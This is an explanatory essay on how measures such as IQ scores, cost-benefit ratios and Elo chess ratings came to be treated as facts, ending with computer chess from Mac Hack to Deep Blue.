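# How institutional conventions became accepted measures of machine intelligence

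## How a number comes to be taken for the thing it measures

Measures of machine intelligence are numbers people use to describe how capable a computer system is, compare it with other systems or with humans, and judge how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. Many come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Seven measures have been unusually influential: a chess program's rating; the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong; a language model's perplexity (roughly, how uncertain its predictions of the next word are); an image classifier's error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs; a chatbot's score in an ongoing public vote; the amount of arithmetic used to train a model; and the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a human would need.

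Each measure began as a *convention*, a choice that could reasonably have been different and that works because other people make it too. Nobody can measure anything without first settling on a unit and a procedure. Trouble tends to come later, when people forget that the measure was chosen and start to treat the number as a property of the thing itself, as mass is a property of a stone. *Hardening* is a short name for this process. Historians and sociologists have studied it in schools, river dams and stock exchanges, mostly without AI in mind. The intelligence test is the example closest to measures of machine intelligence.

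### The intelligence test

In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up. The commission wanted special classes, so it needed a way to pick pupils for them (Minton, 1998, *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level"*). Binet and a young physician, Théodore Simon, tried out short tests on children from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums. They kept the thirty tests that separated slow learners from the rest and arranged them in rough order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In another, the child had to tell a piece of chocolate from a cube of white wood by sight. In the last, the child had to explain the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness.

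In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) limited the result to the child's present state. He offered no prognosis and left open whether a backward child could improve. He also denied that the scale was a measure in the strict sense. Lengths can be compared by laying one on top of another, but intellectual qualities "are not superposable", so the scale could give only an order. His concession that "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure" outlasted that caveat.

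The difference between ranking and measuring matters once anyone does arithmetic with the scores. In 1908 Binet and Simon regrouped the tests by age, placing a test at the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. American translators wrote "mental age", which, Minton notes, implied an orderly progression that Binet had not intended. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. The result multiplied by 100 is the intelligence quotient, or IQ, so an eight-year-old with a mental age of ten has an IQ of 125. The division makes sense only if a year of mental age represents the same amount at four as at twelve, which Binet's procedure could not establish.

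Two American psychologists, Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman, went further and treated the tests "as though they measured genetically determined intelligence", in the words of Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War*. Binet had objected to that idea in 1909. A passage that a textbook from Macmillan reprints has him protesting against the "brutal pessimism" of those who held intelligence to be a fixed quantity. (The contrast between a careful Frenchman and careless Americans is a little too neat, though. Binet's paper of 1905 also states that he sought "natural intelligence" apart from schooling, and that he believed he had succeeded in setting the child's acquired knowledge aside.)

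*The Measurement of Intelligence* (Terman, 1916), the manual for the Stanford revision of Binet's scale, shows a convention coming to be treated as a fact about people. Terman described the lines between grades of intelligence as "absolutely arbitrary, a matter of definition only". A few pages later he held that everyone below 70 should count as feeble-minded, and that 75 might be a justifiable line. In his sample of about 1,000 children, the lowest 1% scored 70 or below and the lowest 2% scored 73 or below, so moving the line from 70 to 75 would have more than doubled the number of people labelled feeble-minded. He expected the tests to bring tens of thousands of such people under "the surveillance and protection of society" and to curtail their reproduction. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's plan to sterilise Carrie Buck, after the state presented a mental age of nine as part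 of its case.

Terman checked each item against his scale as a whole, and later test-builders use closely related methods. He took children of one age, say ten, and asked whether those whose total score put them at the eleven-year level passed the item more often than those at the nine-year level. If they did, he counted the item as valid. An item that agreed with the whole scale in this way, he wrote, "becomes immune to theoretical criticisms". Terman threw out one of Binet's tests and two of his own because they failed this check. But the check can show only that the items agree with one another, and he needed evidence from outside the test to show what they have in common.

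Terman's outside evidence included teachers' rankings of the same children on a five-point scale. The rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with the test results, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Terman examined the disagreements and concluded that the teachers were at fault because they had compared older pupils who were repeating a grade with younger classmates. He may well have been partly right. But a few pages earlier, he had cited the teachers' rankings to support his claim that differences between social classes, about seven points either side of the middle, came mostly from "original endowment". He treated the rankings as evidence when they agreed with the test and as mistakes when they did not, so they could never count against it.

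During the First World War, psychologists gave group versions of the tests to some 1.7 million American recruits. The programme gave the young profession new credibility, according to the teaching site History Matters. It also started a public quarrel. In *The New Republic*, the journalist Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, observed that numerical results make it easy to mistake the test for something like a foot rule or a pair of scales. A week later Lippmann (1922), in *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests*, asked readers to imagine a committee of sportsmen ordered to devise a one-hour test of every man's "true athletic capacity" for his whole career.

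In 1923 Edwin Boring, a psychologist who had worked on the army data, published a short essay, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, in the same magazine. It contains the famous sentence "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant this as a starting point, a "narrow definition" to use until further observation allowed psychologists to widen it, though people often repeat it as a boast or as an admission that the idea is empty. He regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word. He used the definition to correct the newspapers. The army average was a mental age of about fourteen, and the public had concluded that America was a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that one capacity stops growing at about that age, as height does at about twenty, but skill and knowledge keep accumulating, and the army had competent surgeons who scored low.

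By the end of the essay, Boring had departed from his own definition. He wrote that intelligence "is largely predetermined at five", because children tend to keep their rank from that age onward. A stable rank could also result from a stable home, school and set of expectations, as he half admitted when he declined to say whether the cause lay in infancy, the womb or heredity. He had begun to give the narrow technical term some of the ordinary word's meaning, three pages after warning against doing so.

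### From pupils to machines

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) compares IQ tests with machine learning benchmarks. It argues that "intelligent" is a *thick concept*, one that describes and praises at once, like "open-minded", so anyone who builds a test of intelligence must decide which abilities deserve the praise. Psychologists have tried to avoid this decision by equating intelligence with a statistical factor, *g*, which Charles Spearman inferred from the tendency of people who do well on one mental task to do well on others, but someone still has to select the tasks used in the analysis.

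Benchmark builders must choose how much weight to give each task when they combine results into one score. SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks introduced in 2019 to track progress towards general language understanding, used the average of its task scores. Suppose one system scores 90 on one task and 50 on another, while a second system scores 70 on both. Both systems average 70. If the first task counts for 60% of the score, the first system leads by 74 to 70, even though neither system has changed.

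The comparison between psychological tests and AI benchmarks extends to *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers name, and to what happens after a test is adopted. If a school gives better teaching to high scorers, they will do better later, which makes the test look more predictive than it was. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li suspect that AI has a similar loop, in which benchmarks that neural networks do well on attract money and software to neural networks, which then do better still. This part of their argument depends on how other methods would have fared with equal investment, which they concede nobody knows. The comparison is also limited because psychologists argued bitterly over whether test scores were hereditary, and benchmark builders have no equivalent question.

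### Why people adopt a measure and then stop noticing it

Psychologists supplied the intelligence test, but its adoption depended on demand from school boards and an army. The historian Theodore Porter offers a general explanation for such demand in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argues that officials turn to fixed rules of calculation mainly when outsiders distrust their judgement. A profession with secure authority can instead say that a case calls for experience.

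Porter's American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds levees, harbours and dams. He writes in *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need to standardise its methods. Congress had its own reasons to want limits on projects, since every member liked to have one at home. The Flood Control Act of 1936 required a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", to exceed its costs. Porter described the act as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits", as quoted in the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004).

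The law did not specify how to count a benefit. From about 1940, utility companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, forced the question by attacking the Corps's numbers. Rival federal agencies with dams of their own also counted differently. Engineers whose word is no longer enough have to point to steps that anyone could repeat, and in 1950 a committee of the agencies published a common set. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) describes the result as public rationality in a "highly impersonal form".

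The agency's rules still left room for judgement. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the Corps as delicately mixing the objective and the subjective, because it had to look impartial and also get on with Congress. Putting a cash value on a day's boating on an unbuilt reservoir, for example, requires a good deal of judgement. Porter's account explains why people want a number, but not whether the number measures well. A funder who distrusts a group of researchers, as happened in speech recognition, may end up with a poor measure or an excellent one.

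A cost-benefit ratio also requires somebody to put a dollar value on flooded farmland, cheap electricity and recreation on the water. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) call this *commensuration*, which means turning different things into amounts of one common quantity so that people can compare and rank them. One of their examples is a college that gave its faculty unexpectedly large raises. Some professors offered to share the money with poorly paid staff, but administrators refused because magazines used faculty salaries to rank colleges. In her own fieldwork, Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded most of a Yavapai reservation. Residents held that the land could not be given a price, but the planners' method could record that position only as a very high price.

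Most people who use a common quantity never see the arguments that went into it. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied this in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), mainly through the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes that doctors and governments use to record illness and causes of death. It descends from a list that statisticians adopted in the 1890s. Committees have fought over its categories ever since, including the line between a stillbirth and a live birth followed by death within minutes. Neither a clerk who enters a code nor an economist who downloads a century of mortality figures sees these disputes. In their review *World of Standards*, Timmermans and Epstein (2010) describe standards as "ubiquitous but underappreciated".

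This forgetting is useful because much of a standard's value lies in letting people get on with other work. A clerk who reconsidered the definition of pneumonia at every entry would never finish. But people also forget the alternatives to the standard, until it breaks down or a historian recovers them.

### When people act on the number

Binet expected parents to respond to his test. Some would vouch for their child's cleverness to keep the child in the ordinary school. He warned that others, who wanted free board and lodging in an institution, might coach the child to fake "mental debility". This is an example of *reactivity*, in which people and organisations change what they do because someone is measuring them.

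Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) draws on interviews with deans, administrators and faculty to document how American law schools responded to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high admission-test scores. Some placed weaker applicants in part-time programmes, whose scores the magazine did not then count, and some gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment figure. These were all more or less ways of gaming the rankings. The reputation survey, which made up a large part of the score, had a subtler effect. Respondents knew little about most of the schools on the form, so they relied on what they had heard, including the previous year's ranking. Small and partly accidental differences could in this way grow into real ones, as students and donors followed the list.

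*Rating the Rankings*, an article in the magazine Contexts, says that educators mostly dislike the rankings but "can't afford to ignore" them. Even after Yale and Harvard withdrew their law schools from the rankings in 2022, *U.S. News* kept ranking them using public data.

A formula can have the same kind of effect on a market. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives the example of the Black–Scholes–Merton model of 1973, which calculates a price for a stock option, the right to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed now. Every input is observable except volatility, the size of the share's future swings. A trader can therefore use the formula to work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility it implies. If the model is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility. When the Chicago options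 exchange opened in 1973, prices fitted the model badly. Traders then bought printed sheets of model prices and used them on the trading floor to buy options priced below the model and sell those priced above it, which pulled prices towards the model. By the mid-1980s the fit was close. After the crash of October 1987, options that insure against a large fall became more expensive than the model allows, and they stayed that way.

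MacKenzie thinks that use of the model helped make it true for a time. The model's fit broke down in the 1987 crash, which counts against the simpler explanation that it was a good model and the market needed a decade to learn it. If the fit had depended only on the nature of options, it should have survived the crash. Falling transaction costs did bring the market closer to the model's assumptions, as MacKenzie acknowledges.

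In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, made the best-known statement about measurement under pressure. British officials had noticed a steady statistical relation between interest rates and the quantity of money and hoped to use it to guide policy, but the relation broke down. *Goodhart's law*, in his wording, is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised the law to measures of every kind, arguing that an indicator stops being reliable when people make it a target.

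A score can overstate the skill behind it even when nobody cheats. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant included this case in their 2018 classification of the variants of Goodhart's law. Suppose a score is the sum of skill and luck, which are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Someone who scores 20 points above the average then has, on average, 10 points of extra skill and 10 points of luck. The same proportion holds for the top scorer out of a thousand, so selecting harder on the score widens the gap in points between score and skill. The law is a tendency, and some measures hold up well under pressure. A runner who wants a faster marathon time has few options besides becoming a faster runner, provided that somebody checks for drugs and short cuts.

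### The thermometer

Measures in the physical sciences are also social constructs that people standardise through negotiation, as George Bohrnstedt of the American Institutes for Research pointed out in the National Academies' *Measurement in the Social Sciences*. Yet some of them, such as temperature, came to track something that does not depend on what the negotiators agreed. These cases are therefore not enough to conclude that every measure is only a convention.

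In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how thermometers came to be trusted. Early makers needed fixed points, but the boiling point of water varied with air pressure, the vessel and what the observer counted as boiling. In the 1770s a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended placing the thermometer in the steam, which behaved more steadily than the water. It was harder to establish the scale between the fixed points. Makers marked the two points on a glass tube and divided the space between them evenly, which assumes that the liquid expands evenly with temperature. But alcohol and mercury thermometers that agreed at both ends disagreed by several degrees in the middle. Testing which liquid expands evenly requires knowing the true temperature, and therefore a thermometer already known to be accurate.

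In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without needing to know the true temperature, by checking whether instruments of the same type gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different densities, so he preferred air. From 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature in a way that did not depend on any particular substance, and his experiments with James Joule showed how to correct the air thermometer to match that definition. Chang calls this pattern *epistemic iteration*: scientists adopt a flawed standard because they have to start somewhere, use it to learn things they could not have learnt without it, and then use that knowledge to correct the standard.

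Like Terman, Regnault checked whether his instruments agreed with one another and discarded those that did not. Physicists then treated disagreements as evidence against their thermometers, including the popular mercury ones, and later tied the temperature scale to a theory that made predictions about steam engines and gases, whereas Terman explained away the disagreements he found. Both measures began with conventions, so that origin cannot be what separates a good measure from a bad one.

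### Five questions to ask of a measure

Each of the seven measures of machine intelligence has its own history, and the same five questions fit them all.

1. **Who chose the measure, and over what alternative?** A choice with no live rival was hardly a choice. Binet had one: he rejected the tests of eyesight, hearing and breathing capacity on which earlier testers had relied.
2. **Why did others adopt it?** Accuracy is one reason. Cheapness, a funder's demand and the plain fact that everyone else already uses a number are others, and they say nothing about whether it is accurate.
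3. **What did people forget?** Usually it is a caveat that the inventor put in writing, such as Binet's refusal to make a prognosis.
4. **How far did people stretch its meaning?** The distance from "needs a special class this year" to "feeble-minded for life" is long, and Terman's readers covered it in about a decade.
5. **What did people believe or do because of it?** This is the hardest to establish, since people also cite numbers in support of things that they had already decided to do. A statute or a budget that names the number is good evidence. A chart in a speech is much weaker.

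## Chess ratings

### From Harkness to Elo

A chess rating is a number that represents a player's strength. A federation calculates it from the player's results and the strength of the opponents. The United States Chess Federation (USCF) published its first national list in November 1950, with 2,306 players. According to *The First USCF National Rating Lists*, the federation reviewed 532 tournaments, the earliest from 1921, and sorted the players into classes that were mostly 200 points wide. Grandmasters were rated 2700 or above, masters 2300 to 2499, and the weakest players, class D, below 1500. In 1956 the federation lowered the boundaries by 100 points, so a master needed 2200.

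Kenneth Harkness, the federation's rating statistician, rated players with a rule that anyone could apply. He took the average rating of a player's opponents in a tournament, then added ten points for each percentage point the player scored above 50%, or subtracted ten for each percentage point below. Someone who scored 60% against opponents averaging 2000 earned a rating of 2100 for the event.

Harkness advertised the system by forecasting with it. Before an international tournament in Havana in 1952, he told readers of *Chess Life*, the federation's magazine, to expect a "photo-finish" between Samuel Reshevsky and Miguel Najdorf, whose ratings were ten points apart. They tied for first. Chess for All Ages' *The Harkness Rating System* (2017) reprints part of his article celebrating the result, in which he wrote that the ratings earned at Havana confirmed the earlier ratings "and vice versa".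 The "vice versa" is as circular as Terman's habit of checking each test item against the whole scale, but the forecast was not circular, because the tournament could have come out differently.

Under the rule, a player could also lose every game and still gain points, as ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* explains. A score of zero is 50 percentage points below 50%, so the largest possible deduction from the field's average rating was 500 points. A player rated 1400 who lost every game against a field averaging 2000 therefore received a rating of 1500 for the event. Similarly, a strong player could beat every member of a weak field and lose points.

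In 1959 the federation's president, Jerry Spann, appointed a committee to review the system. Its chairman was Arpad Elo, a physics professor at Marquette University who won the Wisconsin championship eight times. According to the World Chess Hall of Fame, Elo disliked how arbitrary Harkness's system seemed. He argued in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978) that a formula not developed from first principles is likely to contain hidden assumptions, and he wanted a difference in rating to mean a definite chance of winning. The USCF adopted his proposal in St Louis in 1960. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) followed in 1970 and used the ratings to award international titles.

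Elo's principles were less a matter of taste than Harkness's had been. György Karoly and Roger Cook, working for the New South Wales Chess Association, arrived at the same ones independently and at almost the same time. But accuracy was only part of the appeal. A club official could do the sums on a desk calculator, and players could check their own. Max Euwe, who was president of FIDE when the book came out, called the system an invaluable administrative tool and "an attractive publicity instrument". By 1986 a later president, Florencio Campomanes, thought it "unthinkable" to hold competitions without it, and wrote of the enjoyment that players got from "chasing and earning the Elo numbers". (Chasing has its costs. The publisher of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* dropped Elo ratings because players were staying away from tournaments to protect theirs.)

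### How the numbers work

The system rests on one quantity, the *expected score*. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so a player's expected score in a game is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. In the form that most people now use, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings make the exponent zero and the expected score one half. A player who is 100 points ahead should score 64%, one who is 200 ahead 76%, and one who is 400 ahead 91%. Put as odds, every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

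Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international chess master, suggests an origin for the 400 in the rating formula in his University at Buffalo course notes, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). In his account, the federation already had classes 200 points wide, and it was convenient to let a difference of one class mean an expected score of about 75% for the stronger player, or odds of three to one. Three is 10 to the power 0.477. Rounding that exponent to one half means that a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. It also raises the expected score for a 200-point difference from 75% to about 76%.

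After an event, a player's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is the player's actual score, E is the sum of the expected scores for all games, and K sets how much a single game counts. When Elo wrote his book, FIDE used a K of 10 and the USCF used 32. With a large K, a fast-improving teenager's rating keeps up with their skill, but luck also causes larger swings in everyone's rating.

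Elo worked through the case of Lajos Portisch, a Hungarian grandmaster who entered the 1975 tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands with a rating of 2635. The highest-rated of his fifteen opponents was Robert Hübner, with 2615, and the formula gives Portisch an expected score of 0.53 against him. It gives 0.55 against Vlastimil Hort (2600) and 0.79 against Kristiaan Langeweg (2410), the lowest-rated. The fifteen expected scores add up to 9.69. Portisch scored 10.5, which was 0.81 more than expected, so with K at 10 he gained 8.1 points and his rating rose to 2643.

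For this example, Elo took the expected scores from a table based on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve instead of using this formula. The table gives a total expected score of 9.66 and a gain of 8.4 points, but Portisch's final rating is 2643 with either method.

The last digit of a chess rating means little. Elo calculated that a performance rating over fifteen games has a standard deviation of 73 points, so about one time in three it will miss the player's true level by more than that. He compared rating a player to measuring the position of a cork on choppy water with a metre stick waving in the wind.

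### What Elo chose and what he claimed

"The scale itself is arbitrary," Elo wrote when he presented his rating system in *Chess Life* (USCF, June 1961). A rating of 2000 had originally meant a player who scored 50% in the U.S. Open. That definition stopped working as a wider range of players entered the event, but 2000 remained the middle of the scale. Elo also aimed for a median of 1500 among federation members, according to Regan's University at Buffalo notes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not have changed any prediction. Even so, the 1500 figure has been used outside chess. When the statistician Nate Silver rated American football teams, he started them all at 1500.

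The 200-point class was not necessary either. Elo said he kept both it and the 2000 mark because they were "already steeped in tradition" when he arrived. At that point the national list was nine years old, and 2000 had been a class boundary for only three years.

The normal curve is a different sort of choice because results can show it to be wrong. Elo assumed that a player's performances follow a bell curve around an average, and he reported that extensive investigation supported this. The USCF later found that weaker players win more often than the normal curve predicts, and it changed to the *logistic* curve, which is the formula above. For a 600-point gap, the weaker player's expected score is 2% in Elo's table and 3% under the logistic formula. This difference has no visible effect at an elite tournament such as Wijk aan Zee, but it matters more in a big open tournament, where beginners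 play masters.

Elo made a stronger claim than Binet, who could not show that years of mental age were equal steps. In Elo's system, a 200-point lead should give the higher-rated player an expected score of 76% anywhere on the scale, whether both players are masters or beginners. Officials can check this against game results. It also follows that if A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, then A should score 91% against C.

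In 2023 Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, showed that lower-rated players were doing better against higher-rated ones than their ratings predicted, mainly below 2000. On 1 March 2024 FIDE compressed the range from 1000 to 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000. A player rated 1000 was now rated 1400, and one rated 1500 was now rated 1700. Their skill had not changed overnight, which shows that a rating is not a property of the person. The episode also shows that the system works, because FIDE noticed that its predictions were failing and corrected the scale, much as physicists corrected the air thermometer.

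### One pool at a time

Since only differences between ratings matter, ratings can compare two players only if a chain of games connects them. If two clubs never play each other and both start their members at 1500, each club's average will stay near 1500, even if the worst player in one could beat the best in the other.

Games between the pools can fix this. Elo gave the 1972 Brazilian championship as an example. Only six of the nineteen players had ratings, averaging about 2318, and on average those six performed about 102 points above the whole field. Elo therefore estimated the field's average at 2216 and calculated ratings for the other thirteen from their scores. The method depends on a few players who have competed in both pools, and on those players performing at their usual strength.

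Ratings drift over time even within a single pool of players. In the simplest version of the system, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses. But people tend to join as weak players and leave as stronger ones. A player who enters at 1200 and retires at 1700 takes 500 points out of the pool, so the remaining players' ratings fall even though nobody is playing worse. Juniors are the main cause because they improve fastest. Elo found in U.S. Open results that juniors below 1700 gained 31 points on average, while adults above 1700 lost 11. The USCF first responded by giving members one or two extra points for each longer event they had played during the year. Elo compared managing ratings to managing a currency, except that the rating official's usual problem is deflation.

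Every organisation that runs its own pool therefore has its own scale, even if all of them use Elo's formula and four-digit numbers. Among the mostly strong players Regan studied, Chess.com ratings run more than 200 points above FIDE ratings. Ratings from different pools are therefore not directly comparable, and this includes the ratings that companies now quote for chatbots. In the University at Buffalo notes, which compare football teams with people, Regan has a higher rating than the Buffalo Bills, but he points out that this does not make him better than they are.

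### A computer joins the federation

In January 1967, Mac Hack VI, a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship in Boston. The state chess federation required the program to become a member before it could compete, according to CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of science and computing. The program lost four games and drew one, and received a provisional rating of 1239, in class D. Chess for All Ages (2017) reproduces a report from the time, whose writer hoped the program would play regularly so that people could compare its strength "more accurately" with that of human beings.

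Mac Hack played in more events that spring. One account puts its rating after them in the low 1500s, and the Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) puts it at 1400, "the level of a good high-school player". Early ratings are expected to vary, since by Elo's table a rating based on five games has a standard deviation of about 127 points. More importantly, Greenblatt got the program a rating without anyone designing a test of machine chess or arguing about its units. The program played people under the usual rules and received a rating on the scale they already used. By Elo's logic this was a fair comparison, because the games had placed the program in the pool of human players.

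In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Ensmenger (2011) describes what came next. Mac Hack became the first computer to beat a person in official tournament play. In the early 1970s the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held computer championships modelled on human ones. These ranked the programs against each other, but a program still had to play people to earn a human rating. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Cray Blitz reached master level in the early 1980s, and in 1988 Deep Thought became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament.

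Researchers also used chess to answer their critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had mocked early chess programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, and he lost. An ACM bulletin gleefully announced the result. A win over a named opponent was easier to report than a rebuttal, but as Ensmenger points out, Dreyfus had never claimed to play well, and his argument about the limits of AI did not depend on his skill at the game.

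### Why chess and not Go

By the 1970s AI researchers were calling chess the *Drosophila* of their field, after the fruit fly that geneticists had used in so much of their work. In *Chess as the Drosophila of AI* (1990), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, credits the phrase to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. McCarthy recalled that Kronrod may have used it to defend himself against physicists who complained that he was using their computer time for a chess match.

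Researchers usually justified choosing chess by saying that it has exact rules and a clear goal, and is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Ensmenger replies that Go, checkers and Nim also have exact rules and a clear goal. He argues that researchers chose chess because of what people had built around it over the previous century. Its notation let programmers feed in old games, standard openings and endgame puzzles and test a program against them. It also had tournaments, with ways to settle disputes, and ratings, which let researchers show "continual and measurable progress" when colleagues working on language or reasoning had nothing similar. It helped too that educated people in the West took skill at chess as a sign of intelligence, and that many early programmers played.

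In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described two ways to program chess. A *Type A* program searches every possible sequence of moves and replies to a fixed depth. It scores the position at the end of each sequence with a simple count, in which a pawn might be worth 1, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself, a method called *minimax*. A *Type B* program follows only a few promising moves, as a human player does. Shannon preferred Type B and expected Type A to be slow and weak.

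Shannon was wrong about Type A programs, which use minimax to search every move to a fixed depth. They were easy to write and hard to break, and the programmer needed to know little about chess. Most importantly, they improved whenever somebody ran them on a faster computer. After one of them, Chess 4.0, won the ACM championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely stopped working on alternatives. Ensmenger thinks this visible progress was especially welcome in that decade, when the Lighthill Report, a critical British review of AI, led funders to cut back. Newell and Simon had written in 1958 that a chess program should find good moves for the right reasons, as a way to study human thought, but good moves raise a program's rating whatever the reasons for them.

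The history fits this account, but it cannot show how much the ratings themselves contributed. Type A programs won games, so tournaments would have favoured them even without ratings. Go also had ranks, game records and tournaments in Japan, so the existence of such institutions cannot by itself explain why researchers chose chess. It mattered that the researchers were Americans, Britons and Russians who knew the game. The later history of Go does give Ensmenger some support. When he wrote, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs, because Go has far too many possible moves for plain minimax. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, needed neural networks to guide its search. A field that had started with Go might have turned to such methods earlier, or it might have been stuck for decades because computers were too slow to run them.

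### Two straight lines

In 1994, the AI researcher Stephen Coles plotted the ratings of chess computers since 1950 against those of the best humans in *Computer Chess*, an article in Dr. Dobb's. The machines had gained 800 points in 20 years, while the humans had gained 40, which he attributed to inflation in the ratings. He calculated that the two trend lines would cross in 1997 at a rating of 2820, give or take 10 points. His graph is an early example of the trend lines that researchers now draw for AI in general.

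The computer line was roughly straight because chip-makers kept multiplying the speed of computers. Chess programmers count search depth in *ply*, where one ply is one move by one side. Coles cited estimates that an extra ply added as much as 250 rating points for a weak program and about 100 for one above master level. Each ply multiplies the number of positions the program has to examine, so a steady rise in rating requires computer speed to keep multiplying.

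The precision of the forecast was nevertheless false. Coles gave Deep Thought II, the strongest program of the day, a rating of "2,550-plus", but his own line passes through 2700 in 1994. If the line starts from 2550 instead, with the same slopes, the crossing comes at around the year 2000. Coles also thought that the line might flatten, or that new hardware might bend it upwards. IBM was planning a machine called Deep Blue with 1,000 processors, and people were speculating that it would play at 3400, some 500 points above any human. On that reckoning, Coles wrote, the machines might win as early as 1994. The article's other date, which came from the cruder method of extending a straight line, was the correct one.

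Earlier forecasters had done much worse. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. When Coles asked him about it in the 1960s, Simon seemed embarrassed but defended the prediction, saying he had meant ten years of serious effort and too few people had worked on the problem. In 1968 McCarthy told David Levy, the Scottish champion, that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy bet £500 that it would not, and three other researchers joined McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy won. In 1978 the best program was far below his rating of 2440. Deep Thought beat him in 1989.

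Simon's prediction was off by thirty years and McCarthy's by about eleven. Coles's was correct, but he was looking only three years ahead. For a fairer comparison, suppose someone had used his method in 1967, starting from Mac Hack's rating of 1400 and knowing both slopes in advance. They would have predicted a date around 2003, far closer than Simon's, but nobody in 1967 knew the slopes. The ratings were useful because they recorded a rate of progress, and it took decades of play to collect enough of them.

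### Deep Blue

On 11 May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Coles had the year right, but Deep Blue never had a rating to compare with his figure of 2820. IBM took the machine apart after the match, and Ensmenger points out that six games against one opponent were too few to earn a rating. Elo had recommended at least thirty games.

Six games give only a rough estimate of the difference in strength between two players. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, a score of 58%, which corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, but the standard deviation of that estimate is about 115 points. On this evidence alone, Kasparov could easily have been the better player. The match is still strong evidence against the rumoured rating of 3400, since a machine 500 points stronger than Kasparov should have scored about 5.7 out of 6.

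Most people cared less about the rating than about what a victory would mean. Simon had claimed that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". By the time such a machine existed, few people in the field believed this. Coles had asked what success would mean for the rest of AI and answered, "Sadly, not much." He thought fast search might help with checkers or Go but not with robots or expert systems, just as someone who understands the genetics of fruit flies is still far from understanding elephants. He valued chess for its "ready-made quantitative linear scale". Speech, robotics and common sense had no such scale, he wrote in Dr. Dobb's, and finding one would be part of the problem.

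The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind in 1996, the year before the decisive match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. He thought no less of Kasparov, but had concluded that a machine can play chess without deep thinking, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. McCarthy was harsher. In *Science* in 1997, he compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

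The critics had better grounds than disappointment for their view, although they could be suspected of moving the goalposts. Shannon had predicted in 1950 that a chess machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. But Newell and Simon had said from the start that the reasons behind the moves mattered, and Coles wrote his "not much" three years before the match. Everyone could also see how the machine worked. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, whereas studies of human players found that they seldom look more than a move or two ahead and depend on recognising patterns.

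Early evidence had also suggested that chess skill is narrow even in people. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how well players could rebuild a position after seeing it for five to ten seconds. Max Euwe, a former world champion, could do it without a mistake, and weaker players made more errors. When the pieces stood on random squares, everyone did badly. The masters' advantage came from their knowledge of chess positions, and they showed no sign of better general memory.

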